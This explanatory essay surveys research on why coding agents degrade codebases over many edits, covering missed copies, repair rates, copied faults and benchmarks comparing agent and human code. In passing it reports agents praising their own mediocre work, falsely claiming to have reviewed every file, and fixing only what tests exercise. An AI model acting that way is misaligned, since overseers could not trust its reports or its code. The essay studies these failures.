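# Why coding agents degrade codebases over time, and why long generated texts lose consistency

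## What it means for a codebase to stay consistent

A codebase is the set of files that make up a program, including its source code, tests, and usually some configuration and documentation. It stays consistent as long as those files agree on facts, rules, interfaces and design. Programs that people use keep changing, so someone has to preserve that agreement through thousands of edits, most of which change only a small part of the codebase.

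Coding agents now make many of those edits. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it marks a programming task as done. Its individual edits often look right, but many of them together may make a codebase harder to work on or leave parts of it contradicting each other. Long generated texts may have the same problem, since a novel's fortieth chapter has to agree with its third, much as a shop's billing code has to agree with its checkout page.

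### How an agent works through a task

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model a prompt containing the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that runs shell commands. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to list a directory's files. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can take hundreds of these rounds. The loop ends when the model returns a message instead of a tool request. The main product is often the edited code on the user's disk.

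Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to a rival agent, describes what the rounds might contain when a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The agent runs the tests, reads the errors, searches for the relevant source files, reads those, edits them and runs the tests again. In a large repository, such a search finds a small share of the files. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an agent doing ordinary prompted work stops when the model judges that it has finished or needs more information. Test results inform that judgement only for the behaviour that the tests cover.

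A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session fills the window, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. A new session starts with a fresh window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes the company as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

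An agent can recover some information from earlier sessions. A user can reopen an old session, and Claude Code starts each new one by loading a file of project instructions and up to 200 lines of notes that the agent saved earlier. The agent can also read the log of past changes. But the reasoning behind an edit, such as the alternative the agent passed over or the second file that also needed attention, survives only if it was recorded in one of those places. The code itself always survives, including its faults. As Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin (2026) write in *Everything but the Software*, "A conversation reset is not a repository reset." In their experiment, agents built a small Python package one feature at a time, and a test from an earlier session still constrained the ninth feature.

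*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) enforces this separation strictly. Agents extend their own programs step by step, and only the working directory carries over between steps, so an agent has to work out its earlier decisions again from the code.

### Local plausibility and global consistency

Suppose an online shop keeps its discount rule in a file called `checkout.py`:

```python
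def discount(total, member):
    if total >= 100:
        return 0.10 * total
    if member:
        return 0.05 * total
    return 0
```

A second file, `invoice.py`, calculates the amount on the customer's invoice. Months ago somebody pasted the same rule into it under the name `price_cut` instead of calling `discount`. Programmers call such copies code clones, and a clone doesn't have to match the original exactly.

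The shop now decides that the 10 percent discount should start at 150. An agent searches for "discount", finds `checkout.py`, changes 100 to 150 and runs the tests. A test is a small program that runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. This shop has one test for the checkout and one for the invoice. Both happen to use an order of 200, which gets 20 off under either threshold, so both pass. The agent may also add a test that a non-member's order of 120 no longer earns a discount at checkout, and that test passes too. A non-member then orders goods for 120, pays 120 and receives an invoice for 108.

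The one-line edit has local plausibility, meaning that it looks right to a reviewer who sees only the code around it. But the codebase has lost global consistency, which requires all its parts to agree. A reviewer could detect the inconsistency only by reading both files or by running a test that sends the same order through both. The next session starts with two thresholds and nothing in the code to show which one the shop wants.

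The mismatch between the charge and the invoice is also a regression, meaning behaviour that used to work, is still required, and no longer works. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin use this strict definition. Some of their runs with a GPT model never produced a priority-ranking feature, which they count as a failure to build something, since nothing that worked had broken. With a Gemini model, a check on consent first failed at the seventh feature and was still failing after the tenth, which was a regression. Counting every failed test as decay would lump the two cases together.

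Researchers usually catch regressions with hidden tests, which are automatic checks used for scoring that the agent never sees. Orlanski and colleagues hide their tests so that the agent can't get hints from them about how to organise the code, and at each new step they rerun every test from the earlier steps. A hidden test that compared the charge with the invoice for an order of 120 would have exposed the shop's problem immediately.

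Real cases look much like the invented one. An engineer at Anthropic asked a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5 to build a tool for making retro video games, with a level editor and a mode for playing the result. The application seemed right when it opened, and the game characters appeared on screen, but they did not respond to the controls. The connection between the character definitions and the code that runs the game was broken, "with no surface indication of where." This was a first build, so nothing had decayed, but the parts already looked better than the whole. The same engineer found that agents tend to praise their own work even when it is plainly mediocre, which is a problem if the agent decides when it has finished.

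### Three things called quality

If someone had already replaced the pasted rule in `invoice.py` with a call to `discount`, customers would have noticed no difference, and the one-line edit would have been enough. Changing the structure of code while keeping its behaviour the same is called refactoring. Tests of behaviour can't detect the improvement it makes, which suggests that "quality" has more than one meaning. It can refer to correct behaviour, tidy structure, or how much work the next change takes.

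Tests measure whether code behaves correctly. To measure how tidy its structure is, researchers compute figures from the text of the code, such as the number of cloned lines. The most common figure for a single function is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through it. For simple code, this is the number of decisions plus one. The `discount` function contains two `if` statements, so its complexity is 3. Its paths handle a large order, a smaller order from a member, and a smaller order from anyone else. Orlanski and colleagues treat a function as highly complex when its score exceeds 10. They measure untidiness by structural erosion, the share of a codebase's complexity found in highly complex functions, and verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match known patterns of wasteful code.

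The difficulty of the next change is the hardest of these to measure and probably the one that software owners care about most. *Does Code Decay?* (Eick, Graves and colleagues, 2001) defines code as decayed if it is harder to change than it should be, where difficulty covers the developers' effort, the calendar time and the quality of the result. By this definition, a correct program can still be decayed, and it can gain value as it decays because the changes that cause the decay also add features. The definition is difficult to apply because some problems are inherently difficult, and there is no way to measure how hard a given change should have been.

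There is only weak evidence that tidy structure can stand in for the other two. In the telephone software that Eick and colleagues studied, the standard complexity measures rose and fell almost exactly with the number of lines, and adding them to a statistical model did not improve its predictions of where faults would occur. Graves, Karr and colleagues, in *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History*, likewise found that the record of past changes generally predicted faults better than measurements of the code itself. Averages can also mislead. The average cyclomatic complexity of Linux fell over the years because its developers kept adding small functions, which lower the average whatever happens to the large ones.

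Research on agents shows a similar gap. When Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin scheduled cleanup sessions, the overly complex functions went away, but they could not show that the next change request took less work. The code mostly kept working with or without cleanup, and one of their 315 runs ended with an unrepaired regression. Much of the disagreement between later studies arises because they measure different things, since a repository can have few regressions and still contain many clones.

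### Decay before AI

Programmers complained about these problems long before language models could write code. Cunningham (1992), in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, a report on building financial software, compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it with a rewrite. Otherwise the team pays interest in time spent coping with code that is not quite right. This comparison gave rise to the term "technical debt", which now covers the extra future work caused by any change that meets an immediate need poorly.

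Cunningham was warning about "failure to consolidate". In a later talk, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalled coining the debt metaphor to explain his team's refactoring. As the programmers came to understand the application, they rewrote it to look "as if we had known what we were doing all along." It helped that each of them had at least a general knowledge of all four megabytes of source code, which an agent lacks at the start of a fresh session.

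Two years later, Parnas's *Software Aging* gave the best-known account of how this happens. Software ages when its owners fail to update it, and also when people change it without understanding the original design, which Parnas called "ignorant surgery". After such a change, a reader has to know both the design rule and the exception to it. After many such changes, neither the original designers nor the people who made the changes understand the program. Parnas also observed that the easiest way to add a feature is to add new code beside the old, so programs grow, and a change that once meant editing one or two places comes to mean editing many. The shop with two discount rules is a small example of this. The description closely fits a coding agent in its first minutes on an unfamiliar repository, but Parnas was writing about people, so whether agents age software in the same way still has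 to be measured.

Meir Lehman studied the growth of IBM's OS/360 operating system and in 1974 proposed what became known as the laws of software evolution. One of them holds that a program's complexity increases as people change it, unless someone works to maintain or reduce it. *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution* (Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2013) reviewed four decades of attempts to test the laws. Every study of open-source programs it tabulated supported the claims that useful software keeps changing and keeps growing. But only one of the nine entries for the law of increasing complexity, a qualitative review of eight projects, upheld that law. The others rejected it wholly or in part.

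That is weaker evidence against the law than it sounds. Most of those studies measured size over time, on the assumption that growth should slow if each change makes the next one harder. In many projects growth sped up instead, but that can also happen because more people join. A fall in a program's complexity may not contradict the law either, because its developers may have done the cleanup that the law's "unless" clause allows for.

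Eick and colleagues came closer to observing decay directly, using the complete change records of a telephone switching system more than fifteen years old to analyse one subsystem of about 2,500 files. The chance that a change would touch more than one file rose from under 2 percent in 1989 to over 5 percent in 1996. Two groups of modules that developers had mostly changed separately in 1988 were no longer distinguishable by 1996. In a small sample of 54 features, the ones that touched more files took more effort. Eick and colleagues acknowledged that some of the spread of changes across files could come from the subsystem's growth alone, and they concluded that "evidence of dramatic, widespread decay is lacking" in what was still a successful product taking on new features.

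Human code decays too, at least sometimes, but slowly enough that detecting it took years of records. If a codebase gets worse over ten changes by an agent, we can't conclude much about agents unless we know how quickly code decays when people change it. The older literature gives some reason to expect agents to degrade code faster, since they often work without knowing the original design. But agents can also search a whole repository in minutes and will refactor whenever asked, and not every human team does the same. To find out, we need a human baseline, such as the 473 open-source repositories to which Orlanski and colleagues compare their agents' code.

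## Why sound-looking steps can add up to an inconsistent whole

Researchers have proposed several explanations for how a series of reasonable edits could make a codebase inconsistent. An agent may miss some of the places where a change is needed. Inconsistencies may appear faster than anyone fixes them. Agents may copy faults from existing work, training may reward them only for passing current tests, and the reasons for a program's design may be lost between sessions. Experiments directly support the explanations about missed places and copied faults. Inconsistencies necessarily accumulate if they appear faster than they are fixed, but nobody knows the real rates well. The arguments about training and lost design knowledge are still mostly conjecture.

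### Places the agent misses

An agent can only edit code that it has found. Suppose a rule exists in k copies and the agent finds and updates each one with probability q, independently of the rest. The probability that it updates all of them is q^k. For q = 0.95, this is 0.95 with one copy, about 0.90 with two and about 0.60 with ten, so about four in ten changes to a rule with ten copies would leave the copies inconsistent. If this model is right, changes that span more places should fail more often, even when each edit is easy.

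Real misses are not independent, however. If all ten copies share a name, a text search finds all of them or, if it uses the wrong word, none. In that extreme case the agent updates every copy with probability 0.95, however many there are. Its failures also do less harm, since ten untouched copies still agree. Compilers can also catch misses, because code that still calls a function the old way often won't compile after an agent changes the function's inputs. The formula fits best where no search or tool connects the copies, as with the shop's discount rule, which also appears under the name `price_cut`.

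*Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding et al., 2025) tested four coding agents on 404 Java and Python bugs that each needed edits in at least two separate places. In 75.3 percent of cases, Codex edited every file that the developers had changed in their fix, the highest rate of the four agents. Qwen Code did so in 40.4 percent. The agents repaired fewer bugs when the necessary edits were less alike and farther apart, as the partial-view explanation predicts.

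Claude Code nevertheless passed all the tests on 92.8 percent of the bugs. Since no agent found all the files more than 75.3 percent of the time, Claude Code must have passed the tests on more than one bug in six without editing every file the developers changed. Some of those patches may be valid alternatives. Others may resemble the shop's one-line edit, which passed because no test compared the two copies.

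A small context window can't explain all the missed files. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running twelve models to review sets of files that fitted easily into their context windows. Even though a file counted as seen if a single line unique to it reached the model, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, saw at least part of every file in 47 percent of its runs. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file. These agents were only reviewing files, though, and agents that edit code get extra clues from compilers and tests.

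An agent can also find the right place and still fail to change it. In *WideSWE* (2026), a benchmark of changes that span several repositories, Codex wrote that a fault was in one project's code but then changed only the other project. The q in the formula therefore has to cover both finding a copy and changing it.

### Damage and repair

A missed copy does little harm if someone fixes it at the next change. Suppose that each change adds p new inconsistencies on average and fixes each existing one with probability r. If E(n) is the expected number after n changes, then

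E(n) = (1 − r) × E(n − 1) + p

and a codebase that starts with no inconsistencies will have

E(n) = (p/r)(1 − (1 − r)^n).

The number rises towards a limit of p/r. The table shows the case where one change in ten adds an inconsistency (p = 0.10). Its last column assumes that no change adds more than one inconsistency and that repairs are independent.

| Repair rate r | Expected number after 10 changes | Expected number after 50 changes | Ceiling | Chance of having none after 50 changes |
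|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | none | 0.5% |
| 0.02 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 5.0 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 81% |

Raising the repair rate from 0.02 to 0.5 cuts the number of inconsistencies after fifty changes from 3.2 to 0.2. To get the same result at the lower repair rate, the agent would have to introduce about one-sixteenth as many. The number eventually levels off if there is any repair, and otherwise keeps growing. After only ten changes, though, a codebase with slow repair looks almost the same as one with none, so we can't tell from a short trial whether decay will level off.

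A simpler formula, (1 − p)^n, often appears in arguments that long tasks are hopeless. With these numbers, it gives a 0.5 percent chance that none of the fifty changes introduced an inconsistency. The formula ignores repairs, so it gives the chance that the codebase is consistent today only if nobody ever repairs anything. At r = 0.5, the chance of a consistent codebase is 81 percent, but the simpler formula still gives 0.5 percent.

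Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, make the same point about the steps of a single run. If each step is 99 percent reliable, the chance of getting every step right falls below half at step 69. They call this only a baseline, because agents can recover from errors. In their model, a run without errors has a 3 percent chance per step of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance per step of failing for good. Raising the chance of recovering from an error from 0 to 25 percent per step increases the share of runs that survive 100 steps from about 10 percent to about 60 percent. They chose these numbers for illustration, so the model shows why the recovery rate is worth measuring but doesn't estimate it for real agents.

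The best evidence on that rate comes from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which studied 2,518 agent runs in which people had labeled where each went wrong. In software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. Errors clearly cluster, although some of this could be because hard tasks cause many errors in a row. The software agents failed to notice their first mistake through their own reasoning in 76 percent of cases, yet they solved the task 72 percent of the time because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Across all the tasks, agents caught their first mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken.

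So the repair rate is probably high for inconsistencies that a test can detect and low for the rest. *ASIWorld* (2026), which placed agents in a simulated survival game, found a similar split. Most of the agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, but they lost track of details when they saw no error. Almost no regressions remained at the end of Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin's experiment, which rolled back failed changes and prevented agents from altering accepted tests. The researchers think these protections plausibly helped, but they ran no comparison without them.

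Agents can also have evidence of a mistake and ignore it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, mostly of multi-agent systems answering research questions. In 72 percent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on that evidence. A language model labelled the runs, and because the sample included only failures, we can't tell from it how often agents do use such evidence and succeed.

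If errors make further errors more likely, success should fall faster with task length than it would if errors were independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports this faster fall for some models. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8 percent of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have solved about 33 percent of tasks four times as long, but it solved 22.2 percent. The average over all ten models fell more slowly, from 76.3 to 50.5 percent, while a model starting at that average would fall to about 34 percent if its errors were independent. Long tasks also differ from short ones in more than length, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

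The rate of new damage also varies with the kind of document. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* that most models could edit Python files repeatedly with almost no loss but steadily damaged most other kinds of document.

### Copied faults

In the arithmetic above, new inconsistencies are unrelated to old ones. Suppose each existing inconsistency also produces a copy with probability c per change. The factor 1 − r then becomes 1 − r + c, and whenever c is larger than r, the expected number of inconsistencies grows exponentially without limit. With p = 0.10, r = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the expected number after fifty changes is about 11 instead of 3.2. Even a modest tendency to copy mistakes could therefore greatly increase the number of inconsistencies where repair is slow.

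Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, looked for such imitation in a task that needed no planning. They gave each of seven models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Five of the models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet within 15 turns, even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

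The models also became less accurate on individual turns as the conversation went on. The cause could have been the conversation's length or the mistakes already in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They marked a turn correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an old error didn't automatically count again.

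Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Length had almost no effect on models with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but they also did worse after a history full of errors.

This result applied to models that answer immediately, and the best agents no longer use such models. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before answering were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for succeeding at a task, which may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The software also removes their old reasoning from the conversation, so they reason afresh on each turn.

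In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) later found the same weakness, and a simple fix, in Qwen3-8B, a small model without such reasoning. Serval had the model process a long series of records and number each one, then raised one number in the model's own history by 10. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When every later message included the true count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

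Written reasoning does not stop agents from copying faults in code, however. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code at the site of a known security bug in real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. In both versions of each of the 20 tasks, the agent had the same code to write, but similar code elsewhere in the repository followed a safe pattern in one version and an unsafe pattern in the other. Across five recent models, the share of secure results was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was unsafe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91 to 42 percent.

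The agents often had the knowledge to avoid these faults. When Sun and colleagues asked them to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 percent of cases. When they were asked to explain the code instead, their explanation in 76.5 percent of cases was that they had followed other code in the repository.

The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need to read the flawed code. In a second experiment, they wrote complete web applications alongside unrelated ones. Insecure unrelated applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points compared with having no other applications present. Applications whose vulnerabilities could not occur in the new one made little difference, so the agents weren't simply becoming careless around bad code.

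An agent can copy its own mistakes in the same way. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that agents solve fewer later tasks when they start from agent-written code. In one case it describes, an agent read its own faulty logic for splitting text into lines and reused it in a new part of the program, and the new task failed for the same reason.

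But maintainers usually want new code to follow existing code, and this is one of the main ways to keep a codebase consistent. In the web experiment, secure neighbours raised the share of correct and secure results by 4.4 points. Compared with an instruction to follow the existing style, a warning about bugs in existing code reduced both the harm from bad neighbours and the benefit from good ones. A copied fault doesn't create a contradiction straight away, since ten functions that all lack the same safety check are consistent with each other. The code becomes inconsistent when someone fixes one of them, and they then have to find the other nine.

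### Rewards for passing today's tests

Two edits that pass the same tests get the same score, even if one makes every later change harder. Rahman and colleagues point out that people judge agents almost entirely by whether the final result passes. If companies train models on similar scores, the training doesn't favour the better design. We should then see agents make changes that pass today's tests but cause problems later.

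In another case from the study of later maintenance, Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to make the `CronTab` component work under Python 3. The agent's change and the developers' own change both passed the tests for that task and the next one. But the agent had fixed only the symptoms that the tests exercised and left a wider requirement unmet. A later, unrelated task failed on the agent's version but passed on the developers'. Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin also cite the experiment *Building to the Test*, in which seven of twelve runs with test feedback left a required library unused or absent.

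A hurried programmer can leave the same kind of patch, so these examples don't show that training causes it. To find out, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one only to pass tests and the other also to keep its code easy to change, and compare their code after many changes. Until someone does this, the incentive argument is a plausible explanation, but other causes are possible.

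One of those causes is poor foresight. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested models on choices partway through long tasks and found that they did worst when the consequences would appear much later. Raising the reasoning setting from lowest to highest hardly helped, changing accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 for GPT-5.6 Luna. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports a related problem in simple, fully predictable environments. Agents that chose each step on its immediate merits went wrong early and rarely recovered, while agents that explicitly looked ahead often recovered. If a model can't tell which design will cause trouble, good intentions or a better reward wouldn't be enough for it to avoid that design.

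It is also unclear how much an agent gains from tidy code. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built pairs of repositories that behaved identically but differed in how convoluted their code was and how many style and quality rules it broke. In 660 trials with Claude Code, cleaner code made no difference to the pass rate. With cleaner code, the agent did use 7 to 8 percent fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes, and went back to files 34 percent less often. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells code-quality tools, so they had no obvious interest in finding that quality left the pass rate unchanged.

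Their result supports the incentive argument in one respect, since a reward based only on passing would give little credit for cleaning up. It also counts against the larger worry, because if untidy code rarely makes an agent fail, untidiness alone may not start the spiral in which each bad change causes more. Inherited faults, such as the line-splitting logic, are a more likely cause.

### Design knowledge that disappears

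In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, which he called a theory of the program. People who have the theory can explain how each part of the program relates to the activity it supports and why it is written the way it is. They can also see how a new demand resembles something the program already handles.

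His main example was a compiler that group A had written and group B wanted to extend for a slightly larger programming language. Group B had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and personal advice from group A. In several major cases it still proposed patches that ignored facilities already in the compiler and described at length in the documentation. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's advice. About ten years on, a member of group A learned that traces of the original design remained, but that "amorphous additions of many different kinds" had made it useless.

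Naur argued that programmers can usually make a change in many ways that all behave correctly, but only someone with the theory can tell which fit the design. He said that a program dies when the team holding its theory breaks up, and that a new team can't fully revive it from documents alone. A coding agent that starts each session afresh attempts such a revival every time. It might form a slightly different theory in each session, leaving traces of many designs in the code after fifty sessions.

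Nobody has shown that this happens. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make "patchy" local edits during long runs instead of rechecking their assumptions. This sounds much like group B, but an agent that had only failed to read the right file would behave the same way.

Naur also had thin evidence for his conclusion that nobody could write the theory down, even in principle. He relied on two examples from his own experience or that of people he had spoken to. Group B's failure doesn't prove that writing it down is impossible, and no member of group B could reread the entire documentation before every change, as an agent can. Naur took his definition of a theory from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, under which people have a theory if they can do something well, explain it and answer questions about it. An agent that could do all this after reading a repository would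 seem to have a theory of the program, at least until its session ended.

Early attempts to fix this by writing more down have had modest results. According to Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, Gloaguen and colleagues tested instruction files that language models had written for agents. On two benchmarks, the files raised the cost of running the agents by 20 and 23 percent and had no significant effect on success. Files written by developers did better than the models' files on one of the benchmarks. The developers may have known something that a model couldn't recover from the code, or they may just have written better.

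A larger context window could help in a different way, by letting the agent read the whole codebase at once, but models do not use all the text in the window equally. In Serval's experiment, the model also had to recognise records it had already seen. Its error rate on this task rose from 0.19 percent per step in the first 200 steps to 1.1 percent afterwards, even though the conversation never filled more than 60 percent of the window. Late in the run, it was no worse at recognising repeats from 5 or 40 steps back. The extra errors were missed repeats from much farther back and new records wrongly reported as old.

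Larger models cope better, as the near-perfect results on error-free histories in Sinha and colleagues' experiment showed. But long inputs still affect models that reason. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that extra text in the input made two such models reason more briefly about olympiad mathematics problems and check their work less often. Inserting a reminder to check everything again recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the reminder worked better without the extra text. Nobody knows how large the effect would be in a repository. If it carries over, an agent that loads every file to avoid missing anything may become worse at noticing its own mistakes.

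## Benchmarks in which agents extend their own code

The most direct way to test whether agents degrade code is to give an agent a series of requests for the same program, keep whatever it writes, and score the program after each request. Several research groups have built benchmarks that do this since early 2026. Each benchmark is divided into checkpoints, and a checkpoint consists of one request and the scoring that follows it.

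Agents do poorly on most of these benchmarks, but a low score alone isn't evidence that their code has decayed. An agent may fail a late checkpoint because its earlier code was hard to extend or because the new request was itself hard, and only some of the benchmarks can distinguish these causes.

### How an early choice binds later ones

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 36 problems for SlopCodeBench, each with three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. An agent starts with an empty folder, and only its files carry over between checkpoints. The specification for each checkpoint describes only what a user could observe, such as the commands a program accepts and the output it prints. It names no internal functions, so the agent must design the code itself.

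One of the problems, `code_search`, starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++. The third adds patterns that match the structure of code. For example, a pattern containing `$X` twice matches only code with the same element in both places. Regular expressions are poorly suited to nested code, so at this point the tool needs to parse each language. The fourth checkpoint adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java.

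An agent might write its Python-specific steps directly into the main search loop, which is enough for the first checkpoint. At the second, it has to restructure the loop or add branches for two more languages. If it adds branches, each one becomes more complicated at the third checkpoint, and the fifth requires three more. An agent that had kept a table linking each language to its parser could handle much of the fifth checkpoint by adding three entries. In one actual solution, the function `find_matches_in_file` had reached 117 lines by the fifth checkpoint and contained nearly all of the program's decision logic.

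The first specification includes a hint of the better design but doesn't require it. Each search rule has an optional list of languages, and the only value allowed is "python". Many good programmers would still write the Python-only version and restructure it when the second request arrived, which is the consolidation that Cunningham recommended. So an agent can do well here either by planning ahead or by being willing to rewrite.

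### The two measures of untidiness

To calculate structural erosion, Orlanski and colleagues first give every function a mass:

mass = CC × √SLOC

CC is the function's cyclomatic complexity and SLOC is its number of lines of source code. The square root makes complexity matter more than length. Erosion is then the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Consider a program with three functions:

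| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 9 | 25 | 45 |
| C | 12 | 36 | 72 |

Only C is above the threshold, so erosion is 72/133, or 0.54. An agent then adds a feature by patching B, which grows to 36 lines and a complexity of 11. B now has a mass of 66 and is also above the threshold, so erosion rises to 138/154, or 0.90.

If the same patch had raised B's complexity only to 10, B would still have counted as healthy and erosion would have fallen to 0.49. One extra `if` statement therefore determines whether the program appears to improve or looks almost completely eroded. No single function could change the score this much in a large codebase, but programs written for a benchmark are often small. Averages over many programs are therefore more informative than changes in any one program's score.

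Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or cloned, with lines that are both counted once. Orlanski and colleagues look for 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

### What happened over the checkpoints

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and scored each checkpoint in three ways. The strict score requires the program to pass every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests, and the core score covers only behaviour that the specification explicitly mentions or shows.

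No agent completed any of the 36 problems. GPT 5.5 had the highest strict score, passing 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 percent). Its isolated score was 28.1 percent, and its core score was 66.8 percent, just below Opus 4.6's 67.3 percent. The best agents usually built the main feature, but they also usually got some detail wrong.

Most of these failures involved new tests rather than decay. GPT 5.5 failed at least one new test at 71.9 percent of checkpoints and failed only older tests at another 13.3 percent. The program may never have passed some of those older tests, so failing one of the benchmark's "regression" tests does not necessarily mean that working code broke.

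Averaged over the models, the core pass rate fell from 64.6 percent at the start of the problems to 35.5 percent at the end. The code may have become harder to extend, but later requests may also be harder, and a run that crashes gets zero for all its remaining checkpoints. Running the later checkpoints from a clean reference solution would have helped to separate these causes, but Orlanski and colleagues did not do this.

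The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times from start to end, even though the agents changed a much smaller share of the code. Program size could also explain this increase, since a larger program takes more reading even when it is tidy.

The measurements of structure are better evidence that the code got worse. A trajectory is one agent's complete run through one problem. Erosion rose in 77 percent of trajectories and verbosity in 75.5 percent. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Larger programs naturally have more such functions, but the average complexity of the most complex function in a program also rose, from 27.5 to 69.0.

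One of the worst cases was the `main` function that Opus 4.7 wrote for a problem called `forge`. At the first checkpoint, it had 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and it used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, and its mass, by the formula above, had grown about eighteenfold. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which handled each of seven options in two nearly identical branches. A short helper function would have removed most of the repetition.

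The rise in verbosity came mostly from repetition of this kind. The share of duplicated code grew by 96 percent over the checkpoints, while the density of the wasteful patterns grew by only 0.3 percent. Duplication is more worrying than erosion because a later change can miss some of the copies. A high erosion score is less clearly harmful, since it had almost no correlation with whether the agent passed the next checkpoint.

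### Do human repositories decay more slowly?

Orlanski and colleagues then measured 473 open-source Python repositories in the same way. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each, 13,667 in total.

| Measure | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
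| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

The human growth rates are medians, and the last two human figures cover only the repositories with enough data. The agents' code was twice as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code, and by these figures it got worse five to seven times as fast.

The growth rates are hard to compare because agent and human steps may involve very different amounts of work. Each agent step is a checkpoint, which adds a whole feature to a small program. Each human step runs from one sampled commit to the next, so in a repository with 3,000 commits it would cover about a hundred of them, possibly more work than a checkpoint. The comparison is therefore not necessarily unfair to the agents, even though a single commit may only correct a typo. Measuring growth per feature added or per share of the code rewritten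 would allow a better comparison.

The programs also differ in age: the agents' were brand new, whereas most of the sampled commits came from established projects, some with up to two million lines. If human code were also very untidy in its first week, this comparison would miss it. Erosion varied little with a project's number of GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, averaging 0.33 in projects with fewer than 100 stars and 0.37 in those with at least 10,000. So the agents' higher erosion probably isn't just the difference between a hobby project and a polished product, although a project with few stars can still be old and large. The cleanest test would have programmers solve the same 36 problems under the same rules, but Orlanski and colleagues report no such trial.

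The agents also had little reason to write tidy code. Their prompt was to implement a program that fully met the specification, followed by "That is all you need to do." Open-source maintainers, by contrast, expect to keep working with the code they accept. Prompts with instructions to write cleaner code did reduce both measures.

Most of the gap between agents and human developers seems to have existed from the first checkpoint. A problem has 5.4 checkpoints on average, so an increase of 0.0264 per step would raise erosion by about 0.12 from first to last. The agents averaged 0.68 over all checkpoints, which implies that they started at roughly 0.62, already far above the human average of 0.34. The same calculation puts their initial verbosity at about 0.41. These rough estimates suggest that agents differ from human developers mainly in how they write a new program, and less in how quickly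 they degrade it afterwards.

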